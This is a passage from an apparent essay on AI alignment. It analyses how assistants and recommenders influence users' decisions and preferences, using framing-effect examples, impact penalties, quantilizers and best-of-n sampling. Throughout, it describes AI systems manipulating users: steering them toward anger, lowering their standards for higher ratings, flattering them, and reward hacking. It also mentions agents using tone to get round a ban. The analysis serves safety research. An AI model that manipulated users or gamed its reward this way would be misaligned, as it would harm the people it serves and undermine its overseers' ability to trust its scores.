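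The same rule can make the assistant enlarge a majority. Suppose 72 per cent of users choose the safe option in one frame and 55 per cent in the other. The safe option has a majority in both, so the assistant uses the first frame whichever one the system recorded, which can raise a majority of 55 per cent to 72. Relearning preferences from users' later choices would not reveal this, because those users would all have read the first frame and the new record would show 72 per cent.

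To deal with agents that steer what they learn, Armstrong and colleagues define the goal as whatever a fixed policy would have learned. That policy would have to ask about the programmes in some wording, so the designer would largely determine the goal by choosing the wording. The other remedy treats the person's true preferences as a hidden constant, and it requires the designer to specify how each frame distorts the answers. The experiment shows that the two sets of answers differ, but not which is distorted. Tversky and Kahneman compare frames to viewpoints in a mountain range. If the higher of two peaks seems to become the lower as a traveller moves, the traveller knows that one impression is wrong, because the peaks have true heights. They say that decisions have no such objective standard.

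Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every set of preferences that the person could come to hold. The disease problem fits this definition if the two frames count as putting people into two states of mind, because each frame is the best policy by the preferences people express under it.

### Approval from someone who has read the message

Under decoupled approval, the assistant draws one message to send and independently draws a second for a person to judge. But reading the second message frames the choice for the judge. Suppose judges score a message 1 if it leaves them in favour of the certain option and 0.6 if it leaves them in favour of the gamble. A gain-framed message then averages 0.888 and a loss-framed one 0.688, whichever message the assistant sent.

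If the sent message puts the judge in a mood that shifts every score equally, decoupling cancels that shift. It doesn't cancel this difference of 0.2, which comes from the message being judged. In Uesato and colleagues' proof, the difference is part of δ(s, k), the person's true approval, which the method is meant to preserve.

The designer could hide the wording from the judge and supply only a description, such as "an accurate account of both programmes". Both messages would then get the same approval, and the shorter one would again be chosen. Alternatively, the judge could be someone who knows about framing. Rachev and colleagues compared the 6,946 respondents who already knew the disease problem with those who did not. The framing effect was 0.28 smaller among those who knew it, and the main analysis put the effect at 1.24 on the same scale. If the two figures are comparable, most of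 the effect remained. Comparing the two frames side by side might reduce the effect more than just knowing about them, but the judge would still have to decide which answer to give up.

Short-horizon approval does not help here, because the frame affects the decision within one step. An overseer who thinks the certain option is better will approve of the gain-framed message, and one who favours the gamble will approve of the loss-framed message. Overseers form these opinions by reading about the programmes. If the designer describes the outcomes to them as lives saved, about 72 per cent should favour the certain option, and training will pass their view on to the users.

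### The default is also a framing

In the simple example, the framing of the default message did not affect which message the assistant chose, because the two messages always tied. They tie only if officials' later ratings depend on their choice and not on the wording. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a frame can change how people experience the outcome, and that choosing a frame is then "an ethically significant act". Someone who picked the certain option after reading about 400 deaths may feel responsible for them, while someone who read about 200 lives saved may feel proud. The following ratings, also invented, include such an effect.

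| Message | Rating after the certain option | Rating after the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | 1 | 0.6 |
| Loss frame | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Suppose the designer removes the incentive to influence the decision by using the gain frame as the default. The calculation then assumes that 72 per cent of people choose the certain option whatever the assistant writes. The gain-framed message scores 0.888 and the loss-framed one scores 0.72 × 0.7 + 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.756. With the loss frame as the default, the assumed share is 22 per cent, so the gain-framed message scores 0.688 and the loss-framed one scores 0.22 × 0.7 + 0.78 × 0.9 = 0.856. In both cases the assistant uses the default frame, so the designer's choice of default determines which frame influences the person's decision.

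Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default from a trustworthy policy, but in the disease problem it is unclear what a designer would trust the policy to do. Experimenters face the same question when they choose a control group. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to* (2025), an experiment with 233 people, compared manipulative assistants with a "neutral" agent whose task was to work for the user's benefit. This made sense because each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. People don't agree on which programme in the disease problem is better, so a designer can't choose a wording by telling the agent to work for the user's benefit.

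A message could also give both the number of lives saved and the number of deaths. This seems fairer than either frame alone, but the message still has an order and an emphasis. The 1981 article gives no figures for this combined frame, so it doesn't show how many people would choose the certain option.

For some questions, a designer can defend a particular frame. Tversky and Kahneman suggest asking "What will I feel then?" and choosing the frame that best matches the experience that will follow. In one of their problems, 68 per cent of people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29 per cent would if the calculator cost $125. Both versions trade a 20-minute drive for $5, so an assistant could reasonably present the choice that way. The suggestion is less useful in the disease problem, where the outcome affects 600 other people.

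### Saying nothing

If the assistant refused to describe the programmes, it would not influence the official's choice, but somebody else would formulate the problem and the official would still choose in some frame. According to Tversky and Kahneman, the frame that people adopt depends partly on how someone formulates the problem and partly on their norms, habits and personal characteristics.

That other person may have a stake in the decision. Tversky and Kahneman repeat the economist Richard Thaler's example of a proposal to let shops pass the cost of card payments on to customers. Credit-card industry representatives asked that the price difference be called a cash discount rather than a card surcharge, since customers are less willing to accept a surcharge than to forgo a discount. A customer who asks an assistant which way to pay and gets no answer will decide with the industry's label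 in mind. A silent assistant also withholds any facts it has, so the customer may decide knowing less.

The decision an official would make if the assistant said nothing still has some merit as a reference. An official who has thought about epidemics for years has a settled way of looking at them, and a decision made that way is arguably more the official's own than one made using the assistant's framing. This argument is weaker for someone considering the question for the first time.

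Several of the designs depend on inaction being safe. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each either leads to influence that the person might not want or is so cautious that, in many settings, only inaction counts as optimal. Such caution works if inaction leaves the person as they were. In the disease problem, however, if the AI did nothing, a different framing would still influence the decision.

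### If some influence is unavoidable, does the incentive matter?

One response is that designers should give assistants good aims instead of trying to remove incentives. According to a Bocconi University article on AI assistants, an assistant steers its users' decisions by what it asks them, and this works well if its aims match theirs. An assistant trying to find someone the ideal restaurant can use its questions to find it, but the same influence becomes a worry if restaurants pay for recommendations or the platform gains from a longer conversation.

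The argument is persuasive for restaurants because people can say afterwards whether they liked the meal. It is less persuasive for delicate states, because nobody can write down what a good aim would be for them. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. They note that people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count when preferences change, and suggest that AI assistants might too.

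The opposite response is that removing an incentive still matters because it changes the direction of the remaining influence. Suppose an assistant recommends two restaurants, and 60 per cent of users book the one it names first. Users rate the better restaurant 1 and the other 0.8, but the other pays a commission that adds 0.3 to the assistant's score for each booking. Naming the paying restaurant first earns 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.06, and naming the better one first earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.1 = 1.04, so ordinary training puts the paying restaurant first in every such search. If the designer removes the booking from the score, the two orders tie, and alphabetical order or the length of a name might decide. Users' bookings would still depend on the order, but the commission would no longer determine it.

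This benefit is real where the tie-breaker is unrelated to who gains. It may be small if the same tie-breaker applies to millions of users and always favours the same kind of option. For example, if descriptions of risky options were usually shorter than those of safe ones, an assistant with a small preference for brevity would push all its users towards risk.

### Information and wording

A designer might try to remove only the influence that comes from wording. The official should learn that the gamble can fail and take that into account, but whether the message counts the living or the dead should not affect the decision. To represent this, a causal diagram would need two routes from the message to the decision, one through the facts the official learns and one through the impression the wording leaves. A path-specific objective could then keep the first route and remove the second.

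In the 1981 experiment, the effect of wording is easy to separate from the effect of factual content, because Tversky and Kahneman gave the messages the same facts. The whole 50-point difference therefore comes from the wording. The messages an assistant chooses between seldom match so closely. One may mention a side effect that the other leaves out, and the one that mentions it will probably also sound more worried.

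The facts also affect the impression, since people can only be alarmed by a death toll they have heard about. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from facts to impression. The person's knowledge of the facts is then a recanting witness, like the player's knowledge in the matchmaking game, so experiments alone cannot determine the score. The designer could avoid that problem by using a single variable for how the person understands the options. But the message would then affect the decision through that one variable, so the designer would have to keep the effects of both the facts and the impression or remove both.

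It isn't even settled that wording and information are different things in the disease problem. Rachev and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation for the effect:

- People judge outcomes from a reference point, as Tversky and Kahneman think.
- People remember the gist of each option instead of the exact numbers. In the gain frame, the gist might be that some people certainly live or that perhaps nobody does.
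- People infer things that the message leaves out, so the two frames do not carry the same information after all. Someone might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, or take the hopeful wording as a sign that the writer favours that programme.

If the last explanation is right, people who answer differently in the two frames may be reasoning well, and an objective that removed the effect of wording would remove some of the information they sensibly used. But they could also infer something false from an assistant's wording. For example, a reader might take the loss frame as a sign that the writer recommends the gamble, when the assistant used that frame only because it was shorter.

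### A user who becomes easier to please

None of the designs stops the assistant's wording from changing the decision, but they do remove what the assistant would gain by lowering the official's standards. Suppose the assistant can add a remark to the gain-framed message that nobody should expect much from any programme. The remark doesn't affect which programme the official chooses, but it lowers their standards, so they rate everything 0.1 higher from then on (another invented number). In ordinary training, this raises the message's reward from 0.888 to 0.988. If the official asks nine more questions, the assistant gains 0.1 on each of those too, for a total of 1.0. The choice between the gain frame and the loss frame is worth only 0.2.

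Whether or not the designer has removed the decision, a path-specific objective that lists the official's standards as delicate scores the message at 0.888 with or without the remark and ignores the higher ratings on the nine later questions. If the system recorded preferences in the gain frame, current-preference evaluation gives 0.597 with or without the remark, because the official's later mood does not enter the score.

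The two approval methods protect less completely. Short-horizon approval leaves out the nine later questions, but if the official rates the message immediately, the first 0.1 still counts. Decoupled approval cancels the effect of a remark the judge has already read, but a remark in the message being judged raises only that message's score, so training will reinforce it.

Brevity led to the loss frame earlier, but here it helps the official. If training subtracts 0.05 for the remark's extra words, the path-specific score drops from 0.888 to 0.838 and the assistant leaves the remark out. In ordinary training, the message with the remark still earns 0.938, so the assistant keeps the remark.

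## Limiting influence instead of ignoring it

An assistant that describes a choice will influence the decision whether or not its score counts that influence. Designers can also try to limit the influence directly by penalizing the agent for changing the person, forbidding some changes, or restricting how hard the agent searches for high-scoring messages.

### Charging the agent for changes in the person

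An impact penalty lowers the agent's score as the person's state moves away from a baseline. The agent maximises

U − λ · δ(W, W′)

where W is the person's state under the agent's policy, W′ is the baseline state, δ is the distance between them and λ is the price the designer sets for each unit of distance. Carey points out that this objective keeps the impact as small as possible for any given level of expected utility.

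In the invented example of the two feeds, the political feed earns 30 more clicks than the cooking feed but makes a calm user angry. If the baseline is a calm user and anger counts as a distance of 1, the recommender shows cooking only when λ is above 30. With a path-specific objective and the same baseline, the recommender shows cooking without any penalty.

The penalty also gives the agent a new instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The penalty depends on the user's state, so the causal diagram now has a path from the posts through those opinions to the agent's utility, and the agent gains by keeping the opinions close to the baseline.

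Carey thinks designers sometimes want to limit influence instead of ignoring it. Politically motivated video makers might draw users into extremism through a recommender that has no such aim. Suppose their videos would move a user from 5 to 8 on a ten-point scale of political views. The recommender gets 60 clicks if it shows the videos and 50 if it holds them back, and the designer subtracts 5 from its score for each point of movement. Showing the videos then scores 60 − 15 = 45, so the recommender holds them back. A path-specific objective would ignore the movement and count clicks as if the user's views had stayed at 5. The recommender would then show the videos if a user who stayed at 5 would click on them more than 50 times.

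With the same penalty, the recommender would also hold back a sound argument that would move the user from 5 to 8. Carey therefore recommends penalties where the designer has a clear specification of how the variable should behave, which designers do not have for a delicate state. Using the user's natural development as the baseline does not fix this. If the user's friends would have moved them to 8 anyway, W′ is 8, and the recommender receives a penalty of 15 for helping the user stay at 5.

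The designer also has to know what the person would have been like under the baseline, which nobody can observe. Carey suggests comparing populations instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Experiments can measure both distributions, but changes to individuals can cancel out. If a site's users are split evenly between two parties and the recommender converts every user to the other party, the distribution stays the same and the penalty is zero.

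### Predicting how a recommender will change its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a penalty of this kind on simulated users. They wanted designers to be able to predict how a recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it, using only records of what earlier recommenders showed and what people chose.

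The designer assumes a rule for how preferences lead to choices, in which people are more likely to pick items they find more engaging. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and the rule turns the estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices. To test a new recommender, the designer lets it pick a list of items, samples a choice from the simulated user, adds that choice to the history and repeats. Carey notes that a path-specific objective needs hypothetical clicks, which experiments alone cannot measure but assumptions like these can supply.

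The next step is to decide which changes to penalise. Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts" as changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and penalise departures from them. One safe shift is no change at all, and the other is the change that would occur under a recommender that picks items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. Ideally the reference would be a person who could see all the content and had full control over how their preferences developed, but nobody can collect data from such a person.

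The penalised recommender scores each chosen item three times: by the user's present preferences (r), by their initial preferences (r₀), and by the preferences they would have had under random recommendations (r_n). It maximises the sum, which is the same as a penalty on the two differences:

r + r₀ + r_n = 3 · [r − ⅓(r − r₀) − ⅓(r − r_n)]

The difference r − r₀ is how much more the item appeals to the changed user than it would have to the original one. The user's present preferences still determine what they pick, so the recommender still gains by influencing those preferences.

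The simulated users gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy with what they expect to see. The simulation also makes users' choices more predictable around two points on the range of preferences, so a recommender could earn more by moving people there. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Score by present preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
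|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement, but users would have got nothing from its recommendations, judged by their original preferences. The penalty kept preferences much closer to both references. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, to below the level of the ordinary short-horizon recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum, so its high value shows only that training achieved its objective.

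These figures come from training and testing on the simulated users, but a real designer would have only the learned model of them. Recommenders trained inside that model did almost as well, scoring a sum of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. When the researchers also used the model to evaluate recommenders, its estimate for the unpenalised long-horizon one was 8.91, but the true figure was 6.33. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated how far the worst one would move people.

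The researchers caution that real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which would take much more data to capture. The random recommender is not neutral either, because what it shows depends on which videos the site has. If most of them are angry, users' preferences would "naturally" develop towards anger, and a recommender that steered users away from it would score worse against that reference.

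### Forbidding influence

In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues turn the limit into a strict rule. One objective, constrained real-time reward, scores each step by the person's preferences at the time but allows only policies under which those preferences develop exactly as they would under inaction:

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction)

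θ_t is the person's cognitive state at step t. The rule excludes every policy that changes the person, so the system cannot gain from doing so. It also excludes most useful behaviour. For example, an assistant that tells a user their train is late changes what the user believes, and therefore changes θ. Inaction is the only optimal policy in most of the paper's examples.

The other objective, ParetoUD, allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. A policy π qualifies if

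EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as the person in state θ would score it. Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one that no other qualifying policy improves on for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

This objective can reward teaching, which the constrained objective forbids. Suppose a student scores a course of lessons at 2 before taking it and at 5 afterwards, and scores no lessons at 0 both times. The student prefers the lessons both before and after, so the tutor may give them. Bob's original self, however, scores each exposure to conspiracy videos 110 points below being left alone, so any policy that might expose him fails, and the system can only do nothing. Diana's numbers are the same, so the system never nudges her to exercise.

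The rule becomes stricter as the system becomes more capable of influencing people, because it covers every state that some policy could produce, including those the system would never choose. If the tutor could also make the student hate mathematics, a student who hated it might score the lessons at −1, which would be enough to rule them out. A system that could persuade anyone of anything would face so many possible versions of each user that hardly any action would satisfy them all. The designer would also have to know how each version would score every outcome. Carroll and colleagues suggest that, if the rule permits only inaction, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

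Both objectives assume that the system has the option of doing nothing, but the official in the disease problem has to read some wording, and the wording affects the choice. In the gain frame, 72 per cent of people choose the certain programme, compared with 22 per cent in the loss frame. Suppose each frame creates its own version of the official. The gain-frame official scores the certain programme at 1 and the gamble at 0, and the loss-frame official does the reverse.

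| Message | Score by the gain-frame official | Score by the loss-frame official |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Loss frame | 0.22 | 0.78 |

ParetoUD forbids switching away from whichever frame the designer treats as inaction, because switching from gain to loss makes the first official worse off and switching from loss to gain makes the second worse off. It also forbids a random mixture of the two, which makes one official worse off under either default. The constrained objective also keeps the default if each frame counts as a different state of mind. Carroll and colleagues advise extra caution where inaction is hard to define, but here the cautious policy is whichever wording the designer chose as the default.

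The objectives can still help with other parts of the message. Every version of the user prefers more money, so ParetoUD would reward an assistant for adding up the two gambles that most people combine badly. The constrained objective would forbid the remark that lowers an official's standards, whichever frame is the default.

### Searching less hard

The harmful messages that people write by accident are usually rare, but training can make them common if they score well, because it searches for whatever scores highest. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises a proposal by Jessica Taylor to limit this search. Her agent, a quantilizer, starts from a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.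 With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring ordinary action.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under ordinary behaviour. Discarding everything below the top fraction q and rescaling the rest multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q. So for any harm c(a) that is never negative,

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · Σ_a D(a) · c(a)

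The sum is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. The designer doesn't have to define c, which makes the method attractive for delicate states.

Suppose 0.1 per cent of ordinary messages are harmful and q is 10 per cent. Out of 10,000 ordinary messages, 10 are harmful and 1,000 are in the top tenth. Even if all 10 harmful messages are in the top tenth, the quantilizer sends a harmful one at most 1 per cent of the time. An agent that always sends the highest-scoring message might send a harmful one every time. If q is 0.1 per cent, the top fraction contains only 10 messages and all of them could be harmful, so the guarantee disappears.

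The guarantee depends on ordinary messages seldom doing harm, and it doesn't restrict influence that is already common. Suppose ordinary writers describe the disease programmes in the gain frame half the time. If officials rate the results as in the earlier example, gain-framed messages score higher and fill the top half of the ranking. A quantilizer with q = 10 per cent then always uses the gain frame, as an agent trained in the ordinary way would. If only 2 per cent of ordinary messages used the gain frame, the quantilizer could use it at most 20 per cent of the time. Chatbots already tend to side with their users, so a quantilizer that starts from ordinary chatbot replies could flatter them constantly.

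The guarantee also weakens over many steps. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose one in ten ordinary posts is an angry video, and it takes ten in a row to create a taste for anger. Ordinary behaviour produces such a run in one of every ten billion sequences of ten posts. A quantilizer with q = 10 per cent that picks one post at a time could choose an angry video every time if those videos rank highest. If it ranked whole sequences instead, the chance of ten angry videos in a row would be at most one in a billion.

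*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that hidden benefits cause a further problem. It treats an action's true value as the designer's written score plus a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive, and ordinary actions lose at most k from it on average, the quantilizer's true value is at least its written score minus k/q, and no strategy has a better guarantee. But suppose nine in ten of a tutor's ordinary messages help a student by 1 point, one in ten harms them by 9, and the written score leaves out both effects. The average hidden effect is zero, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless, yet a quantilizer with q = 10 per cent might send only the harmful messages. If hidden benefits have no limit, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. This matters for influence on people because some of that influence is learning, which can benefit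 them.

Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the written score differed from the true aim. In one, a walking robot earned its score by leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the score fell over. The quantilizers, trained on the best-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximiser at the true aim in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation with the robot but did somewhat worse than it in the other two tasks. The experiments had no users to influence, and the human demonstrations were reasonably good, as the method requires.

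### Tests on language models

Recent work on language models studies best-of-n sampling, a close relative of the quantilizer. The model drafts n replies and sends the one that a reward model scores highest. It can send a harmful reply only if one is among the drafts, so if 0.1 per cent of ordinary replies are harmful, the best of ten is harmful at most 1 per cent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 10 per cent gives the same guarantee.

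Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied how true quality changes as n, the number of drafts, grows. With more drafts, the reward model is more likely to have overrated the winning one, much as the winner of an auction tends to overpay. They prove that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. In the harmful case it rises and then falls, even though the reward model's scores continue to rise.

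Their remedy is to stop near the turning point, either by drafting fewer replies or by picking a draft at random, with better-scoring drafts more likely to be picked. The tuning procedure uses examples that have both the reward model's score and the true reward. That is feasible for a maths problem, but a change in someone's political views has no accepted true score, so a designer could not find the turning point this way.

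*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers a reply's score when the reward model is uncertain about it, and tests the method on mathematics and reasoning problems. This discourages replies unlike those the model normally writes, but it might not affect flattering replies, which may be typical.

Too much caution can also remove most of the benefit. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied random selection among 75 candidates to models that turn images and written instructions into actions. Moderately random selection raised the rate of safe task completion from 43.8 per cent by about 8 to 9 percentage points, while very random selection lost most of that gain.

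None of these three tests measured influence on users. The test by Sharma and colleagues comes closest. In it, picking the best of up to 32 answers hardly changed the rate of harmful ones, although the bound would have allowed a 32-fold rise. A reward model trained on raw user ratings might favour harmful answers more.

### Choosing the wording at random

If no frame is neutral, a designer can have a program outside the agent's control pick the frame at random. In the disease problem, an equal mixture of the two frames leads (72 + 22)/2 = 47 per cent of people to choose the certain programme. The agent can't gain by choosing the frame that officials will rate more highly, and a small preference for brevity can't decide what a million users read. The designer can also compare the choices of the two groups to measure how much the wording affects each kind of decision. A gap of 50 points, as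 in the disease problem, would mean that the wording matters a great deal.

The 47 per cent still depends on the designer's choices. If a share w of users get the gain frame, 22 + 50w per cent choose the certain programme, so the designer can produce any figure from 22 to 72 per cent. Equal weighting, which may look fair, depends on how the designer counts frames. With two differently worded gain-framed messages and one loss-framed message, all equally likely, the figure is (72 + 72 + 22)/3 ≈ 55 per cent, and the majority now chooses the certain programme. Adding a message that gives both the lives saved and the deaths would change the figure again. Carroll and colleagues' random recommender has the same weakness, since its effect on users depends on which items are in the catalogue.

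A lottery spreads the influence across many users but does not reduce it for any one user, because each person still reads one frame. If a single official decides for all 600 patients, a coin toss determines which frame influences that decision. The official could defend the toss as impartial, but it would reflect the official's values no better than either frame alone.

The lottery also covers only the features that the designer randomises. The agent can still choose the tone, the order of the facts and what to add. An assistant with a stake in the official's decision could write a gloomy introduction to a gain-framed message, much as the agents in *MONA*'s loan experiment used tone to get round a ban. To prevent this, the designer would have to write the whole message in advance or also remove the assistant's stake in the decision.
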